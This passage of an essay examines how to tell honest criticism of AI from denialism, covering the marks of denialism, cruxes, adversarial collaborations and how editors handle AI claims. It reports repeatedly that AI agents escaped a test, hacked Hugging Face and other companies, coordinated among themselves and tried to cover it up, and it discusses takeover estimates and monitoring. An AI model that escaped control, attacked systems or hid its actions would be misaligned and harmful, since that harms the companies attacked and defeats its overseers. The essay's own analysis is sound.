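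Mollick's complaint is part of a wider argument he made in an interview on WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025). He said that public conversation dwells too much on catastrophe and too little on making the technology work for people, and that this will leave everyone unprepared. On the podcast he asked critics to try as hard as they could to get AI to do things, "rather than walking away before it does". Bender wrote, "No, thank you." She does not think it is her job to test the companies' products for them or help prove them useful.

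Whether a critic needs test evidence depends on what the critic is claiming. A critic who says that a chatbot can't summarise a contract is making a claim about ability, and needs evidence from a fair test of a current model. A novelist who says that a company should not have trained a model on her books doesn't need to test anything, because her complaint would stand even if the model worked perfectly. Bender makes claims of both kinds. She describes her job as using what she knows about these systems to help people make better decisions about them. People can't decide well without knowing what the systems can do now, so she needs to take account of current tests, even if other people run them.

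The title of *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, lumps together people who deny that AI agents have attacked companies and people who accept this but think human extinction very unlikely. Only the first group is denying a documented fact. In July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a technology company. A 91-page report by outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on message boards they had built for themselves, and had tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies.

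### The five marks of denialism

The best-known account of denialism comes from public health. In *Denialism*, Diethelm and McKee (2009) drew on the work of the brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, who described denialism as using rhetoric to give "the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none" on a matter where scientists agree. Diethelm and McKee listed five tactics and said that denialists use some or all of them together.

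| Mark | Example from health or climate | Fit with disputes over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Tobacco companies called research on smoking the work of an "anti-smoking industry" | Fits some people on every side |
| Fake experts | A tobacco company rated scientists by how far they supported the industry | Fits badly, because real experts disagree |
| Selective evidence | Opponents of vaccination cited one small study of 12 children | Fits well on every side |
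| Impossible standards | Climate sceptics asked for temperature records from before thermometers existed | Fits some critics and some advocates |
| False logic | Defenders of smoking pointed out that Hitler opposed it | Fits nearly everyone at times |

A fake expert contradicts what real experts have established. Whether AI threatens humanity is not settled. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who both helped invent modern neural networks, disagree about it, and neither can be called a fake expert for his view. It is more useful to ask what a person is an expert in. When Hinton made his mistaken forecast about radiologists, he was an expert on neural networks but not on hospitals.

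Impossible standards are more common. In *VET*, Morris (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and "normalcy", according to whether people think AI is good or bad, how well they think it works and how fast they expect it to advance. Morris puts Bender, Hanna and Gary Marcus under denial, and says that such critics often demand perfection before anyone adopts AI. Human doctors make mistakes too, so a program that makes fewer could help many patients. Officials who hand out benefits are also biased, and a program's bias may be easier to audit than theirs.

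Morris is right about the comparison, but a demanding standard isn't always an impossible one. A mistake that one doctor keeps making harms her own patients, but software could repeat it in every hospital that bought it, so a health service could reasonably ask for software that is clearly better than an average doctor. The standard is impossible only if no result would meet it. Advocates also set an impossible standard when they say they will take the danger of extinction seriously only after somebody demonstrates it.

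Claims of conspiracy need more care, because companies do hide things. According to Futrelle, OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had also hacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it. In The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*, published in November 2026, the management professor Benjamin Dow points out that conspiracy theories aren't false by definition. He thinks they become a problem when a person accepts no explanation except a secret plot and treats contrary evidence as more proof of it. He says it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information. But some people believe that the companies are building AI to eliminate jobs, so that everyone will depend on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to every citizen.

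Ordinary greed would explain most of what the basic income theory predicts. Companies would sell software that replaces workers with or without a plot, because customers will pay for it, so job losses are not evidence of one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published ideas for sharing the wealth that AI may create, but firms that feared a public backlash would do the same. Morris adds that there is no concrete sign that the American government plans to adopt such ideas soon, and the supposed plot could hardly work without a government.

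Dow's example from the other side is President Trump, who has called efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, but offered no evidence of a plot. Dow says such theories appeal to people because they need to make sense of uncertainty, feel secure and belong, and AI unsettles people in all three ways. That may well explain why the theories spread, but people hold true beliefs for the same reasons, so it doesn't show which fears are justified.

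A larger problem with the five marks is that they assume a scientific consensus. Some facts about AI are now settled, such as that a computer has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But nobody has comparable knowledge of what AI will do to employment by 2035. People can still be dogmatic about a forecast, but we need different tests to identify them.

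### Five questions for anyone

The most useful question is what would change the person's mind. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, he said, and language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. He has spent much of his career on the proof-checking language Lean, and Fortune suggested that Lean might remove the obstacle. Four months later a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Buzzard's claim held for only a few months, but it was good criticism because he had named the task and the obstacle, so anyone could tell what would prove him wrong.

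Naming a condition for changing your mind can also be a way of avoiding the question. Someone who promises to believe in AI once it writes a novel better than *Anna Karenina* hasn't said who would judge the novel or by when it must be written. A person whose objection is moral may truthfully answer that no test result would change their mind, since they aren't making a claim about results.

Another sign of criticism rather than dogmatic rejection is that people revise their views when a new model refutes something they said. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2021 that AI systems could not transfer their abilities to tasks they had not trained on. In a July 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she said of what came from training on human text and images, "I never would've dreamed it." An AI system had recently joined two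 areas of mathematics to answer an old question of Paul Erdős's, and she was willing to call the result creative. She still wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried first, and did not think that solving such problems meant the average person should fear for their job.

Keeping the same view of AI after a new result isn't always stubborn. In July 2026 Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this had not changed his view of what AI can do, because he expected this kind of result. He also distinguished between finding one counterexample and proving a theorem. A counterexample is weak evidence that AI can prove theorems, because AI would be likely to find one whether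 or not it could prove them. A long proof is much better evidence.

A criticism that was accurate when it was made does not become dogmatic rejection because later events make it false. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected exaggerated accounts of a paper by Claude on the distribution of prime numbers, and reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The article was a fair account of that paper, but anyone still quoting it in December would be repeating something false. This is a good reason to date any statement about what AI cannot do.

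People should also correct their errors where readers will see them. Karen Hao did so when she publicly acknowledged the mistake in her water figure and thanked the man who found it. A correction is most convincing when the writer identifies the step that went wrong, because other conclusions may depend on it. Ed Zitron's failed forecasts would have harmed his reputation less if he had explained what he had misjudged about the companies' customers.

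Another test is whether a person applies the same standard to welcome and unwelcome evidence. Mitchell borrows a distinction from psychology between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on the day. A student who freezes in an exam does worse than their competence would suggest, while one who has memorised the answers does better. Advocates tend to explain a model's failures as poor performance, blaming the settings or the prompt, while critics tend to explain its successes as memorisation. Both explanations are sometimes right, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness and the school mathematics papers showed. A fair person checks both the settings and the training data, whether the model succeeds or fails.

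Finally, whether AI works and whether anyone should use it are separate questions. Lyman (2026), in *The case against generative AI*, gives more than fifty reasons to reject the technology. One is that AI often reduces productivity, which an experiment could test. Another is that "detestable billionaires" own it, which is a judgement of character and would be just as strong an objection if AI doubled productivity. A reader who held both reasons and learns that a programming tool now saves time should drop the first and keep the second. With so many reasons on the list, a reader can easily fail to notice that one no longer holds.

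Mounk's example raises both questions. He quotes the writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross to me" and said she had never used ChatGPT, and he compares her to a priest who denounces the railways and boasts of never having ridden a train. A person can find something gross without trying it. But Tolentino also wrote that people become lonelier the more they use ChatGPT, a claim that requires evidence about its users.

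### Shifting definitions of intelligence

After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people stopped thinking of chess as a test of intelligence. Advocates complain that whatever a machine learns to do, critics decide that it never took intelligence. Bender and Hanna make the same complaint about the other side, saying that the founders of AI used "moving goalposts" to justify their projects during the Cold War and that today's boosters do it too.

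Sometimes it is right to change the test. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and many scientists believed he could count. But Hans failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst hid the questioner from him, and when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been stopping when he saw an unconscious signal in people's faces. After Pfungst's experiments, nobody could reasonably treat correct taps as proof of arithmetic, and anyone testing another horse had to hide the questioner.

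Mitchell tells a similar story about AI. A system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, but it also got them right when somebody asked the same questions without showing it the diagrams. It could work out the answers from the wording of the questions. The test therefore didn't measure the ability to read diagrams, and the researchers needed a new one whether they liked AI or not.

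When AI passes a test and a critic proposes a new one, the change may be legitimate or an excuse. A legitimate change rests on evidence, other than the AI's success, that the old test measured the wrong thing. The critic also sets the new test before seeing how AI does on it, would accept its results for people too, and admits that the old prediction failed. Suppose a critic said in 2020 that no machine would win a mathematics olympiad, because that takes reasoning, and now says that olympiads never took reasoning. The critic might be right about olympiads, but should say what does take reasoning and whether AI will be able to do it next year.

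Advocates similarly relax the standard when they defend Hinton's forecast about radiologists by saying that programs now read many scans well. Mitchell thinks it is almost a fallacy to assume that a system that can do a set of tasks can do the job that includes them.

Some definitions of creativity exclude AI no matter what it produces. Rosenberg says that critics insist true creativity requires inner motivation, and he objects that this is circular because it ignores the quality of the work. It isn't quite circular, since people may define creativity by motive. But a critic who does so can't use that definition to predict that AI won't write popular songs, because the songs might be popular even if their author has no inner motivation. Rosenberg is right that illustrators could lose their jobs to a machine with no inner life.

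"Understanding" is even harder to define. Mitchell recalls a philosopher who divided it into 25 types. She and her colleagues have found that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail oddly when asked about it. A critic who says that models don't understand should therefore make a specific prediction, for instance that a model will misjudge a character's reasons in a story it has just written, so that others can test it on the next model.

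Morris thinks that arguments over the name "artificial intelligence" are largely irrelevant, because it has become a "term of art" and most researchers don't claim that their programs are intelligent in the way people are. That is true of researchers at a conference but less so of advertising, where companies benefit from the everyday meaning of such words, as LaCroix and colleagues complain.

### Refusal as an argument about power

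The best case for refusing AI doesn't depend on its failures, just as campaigners against nuclear weapons don't doubt that the weapons work. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) observe in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that people usually object to hype because it is inaccurate, and propose to correct it by teaching the public how AI works. They think the problem is instead that hype helps to concentrate money and power in the AI industry, spreads AI quickly through other fields and leaves the public without a say in where it goes. They call this *AI entrenchment*. Instead of literacy they recommend contestation, which means undermining the standing of the people who spread hype and organising to win a different future.

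Suppose a hospital buys a program that assigns nurses' shifts and never makes a mistake. The nurses could still object that a distant company now decides when they sleep, and that they can't argue with it as they could with the ward manager. An accuracy score wouldn't answer these objections. Calling these nurses denialists would be wrong, since they aren't denying anything about the program.

But the argument does rely on factual claims, including that hype causes entrenchment. Discrediting salesmen should help if hospitals buy such software because salesmen have frightened them about falling behind, but it won't help much if they buy it because it saves money. Someone could test this by checking whether hospitals renew their contracts after a year, when they know what the software does.

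Whether contestation works better than literacy is also an empirical question. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines cases in which people challenged AI systems, and finds that institutions routinely slow or block change. Even after a court ruling or a public promise, they often delay or do only part of what they were ordered to do or had promised. The paper's warning that purely technical debates tend to take place on the institution's terms gives Chowdhary and colleagues some support. But it also recommends that campaigners systematically document what AI systems do to people and who is responsible, which requires accuracy.

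*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) likewise treats AI as a question of power, and dismisses "human versus machine" as science fiction. It lists the dangers it considers real, including changes in the labour market, growing surveillance, fraud, rising energy use and careless automation of welfare decisions. Nearly all of these are measurable. The dismissal is much less convincing now that 1,200 agents have attacked a company without anybody telling them to.

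Bender and Hanna's advice mixes the two kinds of argument. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) reviews the last chapter of *The AI Con* and describes how the chapter moves from recognising hype, through language and regulation, to resistance and refusal. Recognising hype partly means checking whether crucial information about a system is missing, which is a factual question about each product.

Anyone who cares about power has reason to care whether AI works, because that affects the balance of power. A union that threatens to strike needs to know whether the employer's software can do its members' work. The union can wait for the employer to find out if the software can't, but if it can, the union has less time and had better bargain now over who shares in the savings. A campaigner who tells members that AI is a parrot, because saying so weakens the company's standing, may lose them the dispute. So even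 for Chowdhary and colleagues' purposes, critics should undermine a company's claims only if the claims are false.

### Responsible scepticism

Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". Unlike refusal, it concerns only what AI can do and how fast it will progress. He says a responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss today's systems as stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, or deny that AI can do things it already does or is clearly on track to do. A responsible sceptic also doesn't confidently predict that progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is about to stall. Most fundamentally, a responsible sceptic doesn't assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious mechanism that machines could never copy. A responsible sceptic can still doubt that superintelligence is a few years away, and Williams names Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker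 among those who do.

This is a better description of a good critic than "someone who isn't a denialist", because it rules out specific, checkable claims and requires the sceptic to admit that the other side might be right. But "clearly on track" treats a forecast as a fact. In 2024 many people would have said that AI was clearly on track to take over radiology. Also, someone who says "parrot" only in Bender's narrow sense doesn't deny any of a model's abilities.

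His position also leaves out the nurses' complaint, which is about who should control the technology. Nobody can settle that by estimating how quickly it will improve. A person could meet all of Williams's conditions and still refuse to use AI.

### A critic, an advocate and a person who warns of catastrophe

Gary Marcus does better on the five questions than the titles of his posts suggest, though Morris classes him under denial and cites titles such as "Turns out Generative AI was a scam". He has set ten challenges for the end of 2027, which is more than most people in this dispute have offered. When an OpenAI model disproved a belief about the Erdős problem that Mitchell discussed, Marcus (2026) wrote "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* before giving his caveats. He is weaker at counting, as his score for the ten challenges showed.

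Marcus has also asked for outside regulation, which a denialist about AI would have little reason to want. In October 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning that AI will cost lives and that the industry can't regulate itself. AI can be both ineffective and dangerous, although Morris thinks critics contradict themselves when they call it both. If someone is persuaded to install a faulty program in a power station, the program is dangerous because it is ineffective.

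The hardest question for Marcus is what would count against his central view, that the present approach won't be enough without methods that represent knowledge and logic explicitly. Today's best systems combine neural networks with tools such as Lean, which follows explicit logic. He can count the success of such a system as support for his view, and also the failure of a plain language model. He should say which success, by which kind of system, would be evidence against it.

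Elon Musk, the advocate, gives dates, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check. Marcus reprints the reasoning behind Musk's April 2024 forecast, which failed at the end of 2025. Musk called it a "guess" and based it on his claim that the computing power coming online for AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months. If so, it would have grown about 170-fold between the forecast and its deadline. Either computing power grew more slowly than he thought, or that much growth was not enough.

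In August 2026 Musk announced a new forecast, for the end of 2027, without explaining what had gone wrong with the old one. That matters because the new forecast could fail for the same reason. He therefore does badly at correcting errors, though I don't fault him for being wrong, since everybody who gives dates sometimes is. He does better at separating what AI can do from how it should be used. Two weeks after predicting superhuman software, he supported Amodei's plea to hold back the most advanced models.

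Ajeya Cotra was one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Futrelle, she wrote afterwards that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her evidence is excellent, since she helped produce the report and anyone can read it. The percentage is harder to use, because nobody has a scale for measuring how close a hacked website is to an AI takeover. She was honest in writing "feels like", which presents the figure as an impression, but headline writers will leave those words out.

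Cotra also warned that future swarms might cover their tracks better, or that companies might hide the problem without fixing it, so there may never be another warning as clear. That is plausible, but it also means that a year without incidents could not reassure her much. Arguments that treat an AI's good behaviour as no evidence at all have the same difficulty. She could say what monitoring she would trust, and how far a year of clean results from it would lower her estimate.

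Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and giving a number makes his claim easier to argue with. We can only check it against signs along the way, so he could forecast how many times AI agents will escape from tests in 2027 and whether the companies will find out before outsiders do.

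## Arguing with the other side

Hubinger could write down forecasts about escaped agents alone, but they would settle more of the dispute if he first agreed on them with someone who thinks he is wrong. Few people in the dispute over AI do anything like that. They mostly write about their opponents for readers who already agree with them. In a fairer exchange, each side restates the other's case until the other accepts the restatement, and the two list what they agree on. They then look for the point that divides them, say what evidence would change their minds, and record forecasts that someone else can judge. Several groups have tried most of these steps in disputes about AI, one of them for eight weeks.

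### Rapoport's rules

The best-known advice on how to begin a criticism comes from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett condensed it into four rules, which The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints. The critic first restates the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent thanks them for it. The critic then lists the points they agree on, especially any that most people would dispute, and mentions anything they have learned from the opponent. Criticism is allowed only after these three steps. Dennett's reason is that opponents who recognise their own view in the critic's account are more willing to listen to objections.

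The rules also help the critic. Someone who says that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a chatbot to wake up and hate us has misstated their view. A version they might accept is that training gives a system aims its makers did not choose, that its friendly talk is weak evidence of those aims, and that people would get no second try with a system much cleverer than they are. That version gives the critic three claims to attack. An advocate who thinks Bender's view is "AI doesn't work" makes the same mistake, because Bender would object to many uses of a program that worked.

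In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the first rule, which is to restate an opponent's position fairly before criticizing it, and that following it may often be inappropriate or not worth the effort. That seems right for simple errors, such as a wrong unit in a water figure, which a critic can correct without first restating the author's position. The rule is worth following when people disagree about a whole way of seeing the subject. Muehlhauser values it as a reader, because a fair restatement quickly gives a newcomer some idea of what a dispute is about.

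### What makes a question a crux

A *crux* is a point on which a person would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Much of what people argue about is not one. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic each estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and then consider whether outside testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself to other machines and avoid shutdown. With invented figures, their answers might look like this:

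| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find such an AI | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe, today | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they find it | 26% | 0.66% |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they don't | 16% | 0.06% |

Each person's last two figures have to average to today's estimate, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For the worried forecaster, 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. Her estimate will move by 4.8 points on average once she knows the result, so the question is a crux for her. If she would say 20% whether or not the economy booms in 2028, economic growth isn't a crux for her, and the sceptic is wasting his time by bringing it up.

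The question matters to the sceptic too, since a positive finding would multiply his estimate by more than five. But even if both of them accepted the answer, it would do little to settle their disagreement. They are 20 points apart today. A positive finding would make both more worried and leave them about 25 points apart, while a negative one would leave them about 16 points apart.

### Months of discussion, little movement

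The 2022 tournament in which forecasters underestimated how AI would do at the mathematics olympiad rewarded them for arguments that persuaded others. *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger et al. (2023), reports that participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts but ended with "minimal convergence". The superforecasters put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the experts put it at 3%. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median rose only to 1%, so most of their doubt was about whether such machines would cause that collapse, rather than whether they would arrive.

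Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. However, those people may have made extreme long-run forecasts simply because they expect the danger to come late.

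The tournament's format may be partly to blame. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, but suspected that they had similar doubts they never got round to mentioning. He had also spent so long among people who feared AI that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress was hype, and he had no answer ready.

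Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the results uncomfortable because they left him few excuses for ignoring the experts. He lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. Half joking, he took the superforecasters' and experts' refusal to defer to each other as permission to go no lower.

In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with 22 people and one subject, AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism suggested the specialists. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median specialist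 31.

At the start of the discussion, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median specialist gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the discussion.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the institute judged that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the specialists' opening point, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Rapoport's first rule should catch this kind of omission if people get to check the restatements of their own arguments.

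The groups agreed about far more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the specialists 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years. But the median specialist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the specialists from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived.

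The institute asked participants which questions would move them most by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Near-term economic effects and progress in many abilities were not strong cruxes, although people often talk about both. A highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute has published its code and the participants' forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, and invites readers to find better questions.

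The sceptics said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but real demonstrations would. Three years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. A judge would have to decide whether that fits the wording of any of the 2023 questions, but somebody should ask the eleven sceptics now whether they have raised their estimates. If they have, the exercise worked, though late. Otherwise, they should explain what sort of demonstration they had in mind.

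People new to the subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin, a physicist, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the danger if companies go ahead largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

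The study had no control group or later survey, the speaker co-wrote it, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker. The people who had heard little about AI risk also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour with one advocate, even a well-questioned one, is a weak reason to become that much more confident.

### What opponents can produce instead

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars about 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. No one reported that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

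All 29 people came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so their answers probably make the method sound better than it is. Still, 27 of them would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than their usual research. The arbiters, neutral people who settled disputes between the two sides, could see what each team would have done without an opponent. They thought the teams would have reached confident results that contradicted each other.

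*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), by Shauna Bowes and colleagues, had a typical outcome. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives, or extremists on both the left and the right, are slower to change their beliefs when they see evidence, or whether politics makes no difference. They ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in all and found that the answer depends on the question, as the subtitle of an earlier draft put it.

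The nearest equivalent for AI is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

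The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and that the consequences will not be normal if somebody builds and deploys such systems within ten years. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that present systems should not control anything critical. They want outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they think a secret, rapid leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous. They also agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, a view few people would expect from *AI 2027*.

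They still disagree about what happens when AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no one can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would require long experience in the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment.

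Because the statement gives dates, readers can already check parts of it. It called it possible that AI would match expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 99.95% for GPT-6 on that benchmark. The statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. This looks doubtful after the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reports, though a defender could say that mathematics isn't science or that a person worked on the proof with Claude. Agreement between opponents is more persuasive than agreement between friends, but opponents can still make the same mistake.

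Opponents can agree on general statements more easily, but those statements are less useful. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that everyone needs a world in which people keep meaningful control of their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that world. Huang and Kokotajlo could probably both endorse that without changing their plans.

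### Whether corrections and conversations work

Corrections can reduce false beliefs, though many people think that correcting someone only makes them hold the belief more strongly. That idea comes largely from a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction became more likely to think that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried to reproduce this effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and found no case of it. In 2021 they tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and the corrections clearly reduced false beliefs.

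Conversation can work too, depending on what people do in it. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans tell a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the chatbot responded to the evidence they gave. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) studied canvassers who talked to voters door-to-door about unauthorised immigrants. Some canvassers only gave arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging. Erik Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls.

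| What people did | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fact-check (Porter and Wood) | False belief down 0.59 on a five-point scale | Mostly detectable after two weeks |
| Discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot (Costello and colleagues) | Belief down about 20% | At least two months |
| Heard arguments on the doorstep (Kalla and Broockman) | None | – |
| Heard arguments and swapped stories (Kalla and Broockman) | Attitudes 0.08 standard deviations warmer | At least four months |
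| Described a perfect day to someone from the other party (Santoro and Broockman) | Warmer feelings towards that party | Largely gone after three months |

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small, though it lasted. It would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Santoro and Broockman found no such warming when the pairs discussed why they disliked each other's parties.

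Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots persuade people because they belong to no party. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations lowered belief even when people thought the AI was human, which suggests that the facts were the main reason. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the odds of moving towards an opponent's position were 37% higher among people who thought they were debating an AI than among those who thought they were debating a human, with a margin of error from 3% to 83%. Those beliefs weren't assigned at random, so people who had lost an argument may have preferred to think they had lost it to a machine.

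Most of these experiments dealt with false beliefs or with feelings towards a group of people. They are a good reason to keep correcting the claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water per email, but they offer little help in changing a forecast about superintelligence, since no one can look up the answer.

### Editors, moderators and hosts

A headline about what AI can do should include a date and a measurement, because people will still read it after newer models replace the one tested. "Leading AI systems score below 1% on new puzzle games, March 2026" is still true, while "AI can't play simple games" was false within six months. Headlines should also preserve a speaker's doubts. If Cotra says an incident "feels" halfway to a takeover, the headline should keep the word "feels".

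Hosts should check that their guests disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists about AI companions with pessimists, and three quarters of the pairs did not contradict each other, so a programme that books one of each may well not get a debate. It is better to ask each guest in advance to state the conclusion they will defend and one of the other guest's claims that they accept. A programme about translators should also include a translator.

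False balance comes from treating a settled question as open. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about 53% of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, long after most climate scientists had come to accept human influence. Similarly, a programme about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face doesn't need a guest who denies that it happened. Forecasts need a different remedy because experts are divided about them, and two guests who put the chance of extinction at 0% and 99% give a poor picture of the range of expert opinion. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A presenter can read out both figures and add that the mean is higher because a minority gave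 very high answers.

A correction should appear where readers saw the error, with the old wording still visible and a brief explanation of what went wrong. Because its effect can fade, it also makes sense to repeat the correction whenever the subject comes up again.

A moderator can borrow much from the arbiters whom Isch and colleagues interviewed. They recommend a written agreement before work begins, and some paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads. In a live debate, the moderator could require each speaker to restate a point to the other person's satisfaction before rebutting it. This is slow, and some producers will dislike it.

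### Constructive criticism, and for whom

In a 2016 report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the writer Sara Watson argued for *constructive* technology criticism. She thought critics had a reputation for only objecting, and that the public needed them to suggest alternatives as well. She also wanted to count more people as critics, including reporters who would never call themselves critics.

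The objection is that "constructive" can come to mean harmless to industry. A company that sells hiring software will welcome the suggestion that it audit the program for bias, since it can sell the audited version, but it is less likely to welcome the suggestion that employers read the applications themselves. Evgeny Morozov made a related complaint in *The Baffler* in 2015, arguing that technology criticism had become tame because it asked for better gadgets and did not ask who owned them.

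Watson's advice still holds if critics ask whom an alternative would help. If a program assigns nurses' shifts, the nurses could propose that the ward manager be able to overrule it, or that the hospital cancel the contract. Either proposal gives them something to work for. An editor who prints only the one that suits the supplier has confused being constructive with being polite. But critics can't always supply an alternative. Somebody who discovers that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses should publish at once, even without a better chatbot to offer.

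### A quarrel about jobs, rewritten

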